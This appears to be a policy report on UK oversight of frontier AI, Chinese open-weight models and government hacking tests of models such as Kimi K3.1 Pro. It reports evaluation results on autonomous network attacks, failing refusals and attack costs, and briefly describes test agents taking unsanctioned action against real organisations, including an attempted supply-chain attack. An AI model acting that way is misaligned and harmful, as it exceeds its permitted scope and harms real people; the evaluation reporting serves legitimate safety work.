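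The weak point is AISI's access to models, which depends on companies' cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI thinks a model is more dangerous than its developer does. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government had spent the previous few weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain" early access to the most powerful models. AISI was by then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the effort had worked, but ministers would not have needed it if British access had been secure.

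Testing dangerous models is itself risky. In 2026, AI agents that AISI was running in a routine test of hacking ability took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI published an account of the incident, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a real supply-chain attack, and tightened the security of its test environment.

### Testing a model without its maker's consent

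The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does not need an agreement with the developer to test an open-weight model. It can download the weights or rent the model from a company that hosts it, so a developer that dislikes the results cannot cut off its access. AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro through hosting companies other than the developers.

But AISI usually gets a closed model before the public does and an open one at the same time as the public. In July 2026 it planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way as the other two once Moonshot had published the weights. If its testers find something alarming at that stage, they can only warn people, because nobody can withdraw published weights the way a developer can withdraw a closed model. A Chinese developer could voluntarily offer early access, but AISI's partnership announcements do not mention one that has.

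### The promised bill on frontier models

Labour's 2024 election manifesto, as quoted by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After the election, in the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The technology news site UKTN (2024) pointed out that this was not a firm commitment to a bill.

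The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill, as both IAPP and SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) noted. According to Tarre's *UK outlines cyber & AI regulatory overhaul in King's Speech* (2026), it did include a Regulating for Growth Bill that covers AI, but it included nothing like the rules that the manifesto had promised for a handful of companies.

On 12 October, Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but the announcement did not include a frontier AI bill either. Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but a company that ignored this request would not be breaking any British law on AI. Five weeks later, the Commons committee reported that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The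 government has thus promised a law and kept open the option of introducing one, but has not done so.

### Laws against the harm itself

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to get into a computer without permission or to damage its data, whatever tools the attacker uses. Section 3A also makes it a crime to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it for such an attack, and defines tools to include any "data held in electronic form". Model weights are data, so a person in the UK who posted a copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, and advertised it for breaking into networks, might well be guilty. Prosecutors would struggle to use the section against the publisher of a general coding model, because most people use such models lawfully. In May 2026, the government's plans included reforming the Act. Security researchers have complained for years that it can criminalise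 people who look for flaws in order to fix them.

The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to search engines and to services on which users share material with one another, including foreign services with enough British users. These services must assess the risk of illegal content and remove such content, and Ofcom can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act arguably covers a website where people share altered models, since users upload files there for others, but its duties concern illegal content, and a language model is not illegal merely because it is dangerous. The Act does not apply to someone who runs a downloaded model at home, because that person is not providing a service.

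The law on abusive images is stricter. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, as amended, making or sharing an indecent image of a child is a crime even if a computer generated it, as long as it looks like a photograph. Parliament has also made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent and, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, to create them. Labour's manifesto had promised a ban on creating sexual deepfakes in the same sentence as the rules on powerful models.

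In 2025 the government went further and added an offence to its Crime and Policing Bill for making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material. This comes closer than the other laws to treating a model file as contraband, and it suits open-weight models because police can find the file on a suspect's computer. Legislators would find it much harder to write a similar offence for hacking or biology because, unlike an abuse-image generator, a model that is useful to criminals in those fields also has legitimate uses, such as helping a hospital's security team.

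### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Bill is mainly about the organisations that attackers target. It would update the security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' computer systems. These organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. They would also have to report some breaches that had not yet disrupted a service, and digital service providers and data centres would have to tell affected customers.

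The British Bill requires the victim of an attack to report it, whereas California's SB 53 puts the duty to report on the AI developer. Reporting by victims works equally well for attacks with open and closed models, although a victim may not know whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

The Bill was still not law on 5 December 2026. It began in the Commons, and UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists a February version as amended in committee, a version reintroduced in May after the new session began, and a Lords version from June. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported.

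The government proposed two additions that matter for AI during the year. The first, in August, would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors, on national security grounds, to stop buying from a particular technology supplier or to disable or remove its products. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) explains that ministers adapted this from the powers they had used to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of Britain's 5G networks, but the new version would let them act without naming the supplier in public. If the power covers AI models, a minister could tell a water company to delete its copy of Qwen. The government could enforce the order because the company is in Britain, but the order would not affect a criminal who had the same file.

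The government tabled the second addition on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring, with the details left to later regulations and a consultation. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and penalise those that refuse. In that interpretation, the developer of an open-weight model could count as a critical supplier if an energy company built a system on the model.

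If Smith is right, this would be the first British power to demand tests from a developer. But it would apply only if an essential service used the model, so it presumably would not cover a model that only hackers used. The regulations would also have to define what makes a developer a "supplier" when it has no contract with the energy company and may not know the company exists. Smith complains that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament had hardly any time to examine it, which is a fair objection to a power this broad.

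### Testing as advance warning

AISI cannot stop a release, but its tests help defenders. The most capable hacking models have so far been closed, and open-weight models have reached similar ability some months later. AISI measures this delay, which it estimated at four to seven months in summer 2026, and treats it as time to prepare. Defenders can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards.

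In April 2026, AISI saw a jump in hacking ability in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open-weight models continued to trail closed ones by the same delay, they would catch up between August and November. AISI warned that its measurements could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump, so the dates are a planning assumption rather than a forecast. AISI published its estimate of the delay only that summer, so an organisation that first learned of it then had at most a few months to prepare.

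The NCSC therefore advises organisations to get the basics of security right and to use AI in their own defence, and it has worked with AISI on how defenders can do so. In two government pilot programmes, officials used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories belonging to 18 departments. Narayan announced in October that the programme would expand.

The Commons committee points out, however, that discovering vulnerabilities protects services only if people can identify the affected systems and install the repairs. This is slow in a hospital with old equipment. In November, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" in *Cyber chief* for leaving British organisations exposed. If the delay keeps shrinking, slower organisations will run out of time first. They also need access to the closed models, nearly all of which belong to American companies.

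Advance warning is less useful against harms other than hacking. A software company can release a fix within days, but a few months is little time to develop or stockpile a vaccine, and no software fix protects children from people who use image generators to make abusive images of them. AISI's published estimate of the delay covers only hacking, and AISI cautions against applying it to other harms.

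### Does Britain need power as well as knowledge?

The best argument for the British approach is that companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models, so a British licensing law would have little power over the developers that matter most. It would have the least power over a Chinese company that releases an open model and sells nothing in Britain, but AISI can still warn British organisations about that model. Strict rules could also make Britain lose early access to the closed models that its defenders need. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation, though companies also delay launches for commercial reasons.

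The Commons committee accepts that AISI's work is excellent and that most leading developers are beyond British jurisdiction, but not that Britain should therefore rely on goodwill. It argues that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks are acceptable. The ten gaps it identifies include the lack of a legal right to test models, the lack of a power to halt their deployment, and insufficient safeguards for "irreversible release", such as publishing weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how different countries treat open-weight models, similarly found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer may publish a powerful model. It proposes that developers should have to demonstrate safety first, with more openness for models that pose less risk.

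*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that presented itself as a world leader while struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address. A month earlier, members of the House of Lords had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). Such a "kill switch" could work on a data centre in Britain or on a service that a company runs for British customers, but not on copies of a model on private machines abroad.

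The committee's proposals would likewise affect closed models much more than Chinese open ones. A legal right of access would guarantee the early testing that American companies now allow voluntarily, but it would add little for Kimi K3, which AISI can already download. A power to halt deployment could keep an open model out of British products and cloud services, but people elsewhere could still use it, including against British targets. The committee therefore also wants an international convention on AI safety, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure one.

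## Why do Chinese companies publish their weights, and who uses them?

Companies in China, the United States and the United Kingdom are largely free to publish the weights of a powerful model. Most leading Chinese developers do so, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed. Business reasons explain most of the difference. Chinese companies have too few chips to serve the world themselves, many foreign customers will not send their data to a Chinese service, and a start-up that gives away a strong model can become famous quickly. The Chinese government encourages openness, but it mostly backed a choice companies were already making.

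### Too few chips

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, answered investors' questions for four hours in May 2026. A transcript leaked on 23 July, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation reported that, in the transcript, Liang said China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, but its gist is probably genuine, since Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek paused its next fundraising partly because Liang was frustrated by reports of these comments.

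Spending figures also point to a large gap. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, cites estimates that four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Bank of America estimated up to $98 billion for China, which is still less than a third of the American figure.

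A developer needs chips both to train a model and to answer customers' requests. If it publishes the weights, a customer in Frankfurt can run the model on chips rented from an American cloud company, and the developer can save its own chips for training. It gives up that customer's money, but a developer without spare chips could not have served the customer anyway. Outside developers may also improve the model at their own expense. American export rules make publishing the weights more attractive by limiting which chips China can buy.

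### Fame and trust

Zhipu (Z.ai) kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, told ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook* that the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind. The company saw that publishing a model could make it famous and that it could still earn money from its API and partnerships. Li's advice was to grow the market first ("expand the cake first") and then take a share of it.

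Li also said that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". Publishing the weights partly addresses that distrust, because customers can then use the model without sending data to China.

The recognition that open releases bring also helps companies hire and raise money. Meinhardt and colleagues found that researchers at Chinese laboratories see open releases as a way to gain credibility abroad. Luong gives the example of MiniMax, whose shares doubled on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, that investors were rewarding openness.

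Once a few good models are free, rivals find it harder to charge for theirs. The head of the search company Baidu had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but Baidu published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Hugging Face (2026) counted no Baidu releases on its site in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025.

Companies that publish their weights can still earn revenue. Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud service, and DeepSeek has reportedly installed models on the premises of Chinese public bodies. According to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, Liang told investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open, and that openness was compatible with making money. The Low Down reported that Liang personally supplied 40% of the money in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which allows him to be patient. Meinhardt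 and colleagues are less sure that these strategies will be profitable.

### Chinese chips and state support

Liang reportedly said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Nvidia also benefits from CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. When the weights of a popular model are public, any Chinese chip maker can tune its hardware and software to run that model well. Some Chinese chips are now good enough for training as well. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan released a trillion-parameter model that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, according to *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in 人民日报, the Communist Party's main newspaper.

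This explains the government's interest better than it explains any one company's decision to publish. A developer could give its weights to Huawei privately and get most of the same help. Publishing them helps every chip maker in the country, including those the developer will never buy from.

The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI throughout the economy, and encourages academic institutions to give researchers credit for open-source work. Luong found that the governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou had each invested millions in open-source AI. Some poorer regions have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, but this helps companies with closed models just as much.

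DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after its V3 model had attracted attention. Fortune reported that the state has since invested through a national AI fund, which backed DeepSeek's first funding round. The round raised $7 billion and closed in June 2026.

Foreign policy is another motive. Chinese leaders have promised to help developing countries with AI, and open models are a cheap way to do it. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, hopes that countries that adopt the models will also "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. That may be optimistic, because a ministry that has downloaded Qwen can retrain it to suit local rules without adopting China's.

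### The companies that hold back

Some Chinese companies choose to keep models closed, as ByteDance does with Doubao and Alibaba with Qwen 3 Max. Both can sell closed models through their cloud businesses. Li told AI Proem that Zhipu has no such business, so the model itself has to be the selling point. ByteDance also publishes some models, and one of them, a small video-captioning model built on Qwen, was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025.

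Some of the start-ups have become more cautious too. In August 2026 DeepSeek offered an updated V4 Pro through its API only, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) could not confirm whether the weights would follow. DeepSeek also raised its output prices that month to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Developers have a commercial reason to delay publication, because they can charge for a model more easily while nobody else can host it. Willison noted that Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 without weights in November and promised to publish them after "necessary safety hardening". This explanation is believable, because Z.ai had also delayed GLM-5.3 for safety reasons and then published it. Moonshot, by contrast, published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro that month.

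### What the download figures measure

In the most quoted comparison, models from Chinese developers account for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads and models from American developers for 15.8%. The figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which analysed Hugging Face's internal records. They cover only models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and count at most one download per user per day. Most of the other downloads were of files uploaded by individuals or by online groups with no clear nationality. Many of these uploaders repackage other people's models, so a compressed copy of Qwen may not count as Chinese.

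*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used a narrower set of about 1,500 leading language models and, for recent months, counted every request for a model's files. It assigned each model to the country where its developer is headquartered, so no large group of models was left without a country. It also measured traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models.

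| Source | Period | What it counts | Chinese | American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | Downloads of new models of all kinds, one per user per day | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | Year before March 2026 | Downloads on its site | 41% | Below 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | Downloads of leading language models | 1.15 billion (56%) | 723 million (35%) |
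| Lambert and Brand | January 2026 | Text processed by the ten most used open models on OpenRouter | 72.7% | Most of the rest |

Hugging Face's chief executive was still quoting the 41% figure in the summer of 2026, but it describes an earlier period. China is ahead in all four rows, but each row measures something different, so they do not show its share rising from 17% to 73%.

The Chinese government and Alibaba report far larger totals. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, whereas Lambert and Brand had counted 942 million over more than two years. Alibaba may have included downloads from other websites. China's industry ministry puts total downloads of all Chinese open models above 10 billion.

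Downloads can overstate use, because software companies' automated tests repeatedly fetch the same small models, or understate it, because a cloud company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers. OpenRouter measures actual use, but Longpre and colleagues consider its customers unrepresentative and its figures skewed towards models hard to get elsewhere.

Model size matters even more for judging risk. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which summarises Hugging Face's summer report, reports that models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads for which the size is known, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Six small Qwen models had about as many downloads in February 2026 as six rival developers' models combined. Most downloads of Chinese AI are therefore of models far smaller than Kimi K3, and China's share of downloads is a poor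 measure of how many people have a model that could help with a serious attack.

Derivatives, the new versions that people make from an existing model, are better evidence that someone has worked with it. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen in March 2026. The number was 151,448 by the summer report, which Constellation Research quotes as 2.6 times Meta's total. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) reports that it had passed 170,000 by 1 December. But many derivatives are just compressed copies, and 85.6% of all models on the site have had fewer than 200 downloads.

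### Start-ups and governments

A partner at the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that 80% of US start-ups build on Chinese models. Luong's paper reports the figure as a rough estimate, which is less reliable than a survey because one investor sees only some of the country's start-ups. There is firmer evidence for individual companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service chatbots.

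Low price is a large part of these models' appeal. GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, 龙 describes how companies now send simple tasks to cheap models, often Chinese ones, and keep the expensive ones for difficult work. Mozilla's survey of developers found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and many used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, mainly because they are harder to deploy and maintain.

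Singapore's national AI programme built a version of Sea-Lion, its language model for Southeast Asia, on Qwen, which already supported 119 languages. In South Korea, a think tank examined 1,845 models that local accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports that 49.3% were based on Chinese models, up from 22% in 2025, and 35.9% on American ones. South Korean developers were evidently not choosing Chinese models for lack of alternatives, since the country has capable AI companies of its own and a close alliance with the United States.

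### American open models

Meta's Llama was the standard choice for much of 2024, but Qwen overtook it in total downloads in September 2025. Meta has since turned partly to closed models.

Chip makers have taken over much of Meta's role. Nvidia and AMD each put more than 200 new models on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, more than anyone else, often adapting them to their own hardware. These companies release free models to promote their chips. Some American open models are large, such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion parameters, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion. But in five of those seven months, the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese one never had fewer than 754 billion. Most American open releases above 100 billion parameters were adapted from Chinese models.

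In March 2026, Reflection AI, another American start-up, announced a data centre partnership with South Korea that would also bring frontier open-weight models there. Hugging Face's summer list of the main large, original American models did not include one from Reflection.

Size is only a rough guide to ability, and how far American open models lag depends on the test. In December 2025, 22 Chinese models ranked above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on Chatbot Arena, where people pick the better of two anonymous answers. The top Chinese model led by 74 points, which means, by the usual formula, that people would prefer its answer about 60% of the time. But only three of those 22 models scored higher than OpenAI's on an index combining ten other tests. More recent evidence still favours Chinese models. GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the leading open-weight model, came out in June 2026, the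 same month Nvidia was releasing versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra. In August, seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten were Chinese.

Users are willing to switch models. Lambert and Brand found that gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super got 17 to 20 times the downloads they would expect for models of that size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 got fewer than expected. China's lead may therefore be due as much to American companies publishing few strong models as to users preferring Chinese ones.

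### Law, chips or commerce?

Permissive law explains very little of the difference between China and the United States, because American law is permissive too. In Luong's count, open models have outnumbered closed ones in China since 2023, while the United States has always had more closed models. Zhipu and Baidu moved from closed to open without any change in the law on weights, and ByteDance kept Doubao closed under the same rules.

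The chip shortage explains more, but it cannot be the whole reason either. ByteDance faces the same American export controls as its rivals, and Zhipu did not have plenty of chips when it kept its flagship closed in 2024. The shortage probably matters most to companies without a large cloud business, which also have the most to gain from fame and from customers who would never use a service hosted in China. The best single explanation is a company's commercial position, made worse by the shortage.

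Chinese law still matters because a strict rule would cut off the future supply of many of the strongest open models, including the base models for much American work. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their weights without a new law, if they had enough chips and enough trust abroad to earn more from closed models.

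## How capable are the published models, and do their safeguards hold?

In British government tests, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro attacked simulated company networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks. The newest closed models are still much better at hacking than Kimi. Public evidence on biological and chemical weapons is more limited, but Chinese models' refusals in those fields also fail when someone deliberately tries to bypass them.

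### Ability and refusal

Testers need different methods to measure what a model can do and what it refuses to do. They measure ability by switching off as many safeguards as they can, giving the model tools and letting it work for a long time. They measure refusals by asking for something harmful, first plainly and then in ways meant to get round the safeguards.

The two results can differ widely. A weak model that answers every question about nerve agents may add little danger, because many of its answers will be wrong. A strong model that reliably refuses such questions is fairly safe while its refusals remain in place, but people can remove them if the model is open-weight. Ability is therefore the better guide to what a determined attacker can get. Refusals matter more for the much larger number of people who use the model without modifying it.

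### The lag on hacking in July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. For each open model, its researchers looked for a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases.

They used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates without its source code). AISI grades these tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen were for technical people with little security background, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

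At all four levels of difficulty, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

For the second kind of test, AISI used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for hacking even when it was new.

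AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on these results. The lower figure comes from the short tasks and the higher one from the ranges. AISI puts more trust in the short tasks because it has many more of them. It is also hard to tell why a model stalls halfway through a range. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or have lost track of a long plan.

In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months, according to AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September. Outsiders can't check those tests in the same detail, but CAISI's reports from the period also show a clear gap. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5% and its open-weight model, gpt-oss, solved 49.5%. In April 2026, CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about eight months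 behind the frontier. That estimate covers general ability as well as hacking, so it does not contradict AISI's shorter one.

Chinese open models were cheaper on the short tasks as well as on the ranges. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost 28 cents. At that difference, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, and may do better with the cheaper model even if it is somewhat weaker. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and other hosting companies might charge different amounts.

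### Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together that same month, a few days before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the model as clearly better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

The testers first used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The testers tell the model about a flaw, and the model has to turn it into a working attack, or exploit. It begins by crashing the software, then tries to read and write memory that should be off limits, and finally to run any code on the target's machine.

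*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The gap was widest at the last and most dangerous stage, full code execution. K3 did not achieve it on any of the 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20. K3's score therefore reflects partial progress, such as causing crashes, rather than finished exploits.

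K3 did better on "The Last Ones". It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, the best two in six and seven attempts out of ten. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

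One success in ten is a very rough measurement, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.3% and 45%. But even a low rate can be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. With a 10% chance each time, 22 independent attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). Attempts on a real network would be less independent, because an early failure might alert the victim.

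K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. AISI and CAISI could run only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have been much weaker at exploits than at other work because of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacking computers, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few good examples of exploit development. If Moonshot trained K3 on such a collection, K3 could have learned Claude's general skills without this one. The scores also fit a simpler explanation, that exploit development is hard and Moonshot had not yet worked on it much.

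### Kimi K3.1 Pro catches up with June's closed models

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, supersedes its July results. It compares Moonshot's newer model with Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. AISI calls it the first open-weight model to reach this level.

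Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes the ranges:

- "Doing Life" is a small corporate network that follows basic security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, and the weaker ways of logging in are switched off. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps.
- In "Doing Life Advanced" the model starts outside with no passwords, and its only target is a vulnerable website. The machines have up-to-date software, and user accounts have fewer privileges.
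- "Zero Energy" has no deliberate weakness, and security reviewers had found no way in.

The results on the old and new ranges were as follows.

| Range | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2: step 11 of 32 on average | Opus 4.5: about as far |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3: step 17 on average, 1 full attack in 10 | Best American models: step 28.5 on average |
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro: step 20 of 23 on average, 3 full attacks in 10 | Mythos 5: step 19 on average, 2 full attacks in 10 |
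| Doing Life Advanced | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1 full attack in 10 | Mythos 5: step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy | Kimi K3.1 Pro: none in 12 | Mythos 5: none in 12; GPT-6 Astra models: every completed run |

K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had comparable results on the first two new ranges. K3.1 Pro finished slightly ahead, but there were too few attempts for the difference to be meaningful.

A successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. An attacker would also have to pay for failed runs, and if those cost about the same, each success would come to around $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Either sum is trivial for a criminal group hoping to extort a company. Running the model privately is much more expensive because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same number as K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face.

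Moonshot had announced in October that it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. In AISI's tests, K3.1 Pro still did at least as well as Mythos 5 on whole-network attacks. Moonshot may still have weakened the model, because it might otherwise have done better, and AISI did not test exploit development, where K3 had been weakest.

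### How long is the lag now?

AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held. K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, within the four to seven months that AISI estimated in July.

The length of the delay depends partly on which dates one uses. It is about five months if one counts to the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights. Until then, the model was available only through Moonshot's own service, and Moonshot could still monitor users and close accounts. The delay is about seven months if one also starts the count in April, when Mythos Preview made the big jump. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Mythos 5 was only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks.

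AISI's July figures were not enough to predict whether an open model would repeat April's jump, but K3.1 Pro has done so in attacks on whole networks, and within the period that the estimate implied. The lag is about as long as before, but defenders are worse off because the abilities that open models gain at the end of it are much greater.

K3.1 Pro was much closer to the frontier in general ability. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that it scored 55 at launch on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Yet the GPT-6 Astra models broke into Zero Energy in every run they completed, and K3.1 Pro never did. General rankings are therefore a poor guide to how well a model can hack, which is a problem for any rule that uses them to decide which models need control.

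Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027. If that happens, anyone with enough hardware could run a model that can break into networks like Zero Energy.

### How far the tests resemble real attacks

The ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company would be. Nobody monitors the network or responds to the intrusion, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. All the ranges except Zero Energy also contain an attack route that AISI put there on purpose. The new ranges are more realistic than "The Last Ones", because K3.1 Pro had to work around antivirus software, but they leave out cloud services, which most companies now use.

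The results therefore apply most directly to organisations with few defences. The network of a small firm with old software and no security staff resembles a range without defenders. The failures on Zero Energy suggest that a network with no known weaknesses could still keep out K3.1 Pro in late 2026, which is encouraging for better-defended organisations.

Other features of the tests make open models look less dangerous than they are. AISI thought its July set-up probably underestimated the models slightly, because it had not tried to maximise each one's performance. An attacker can retrain an open model on examples of successful attacks, or build better tools around it. In December AISI tested K3.1 Pro through an API, exactly as Moonshot released it, so it did not test what a specialised version could do.

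In both the July and December tests, the closed models ran with safeguards switched off because AISI and CAISI wanted to measure their full ability. The public cannot use them that way. For a criminal without special access, K3.1 Pro may already be more useful because it refused nothing, while a closed model would block many of the same requests. This may be true even though some closed models are better at hacking.

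Sceptics doubt that this level of ability is as alarming as it sounds. One of their arguments, which Epoch AI mentions, is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its launch. That is a fair point against the most dramatic predictions. But OpenAI could monitor how people used GPT-5.5, which is a closed model, so its launch is weaker evidence about a model that people can run unobserved.

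### Biology and chemistry

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated the lag only for hacking. In biology and chemistry, it has found that the best models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed, but these results do not show how soon a Chinese open model could do the same.

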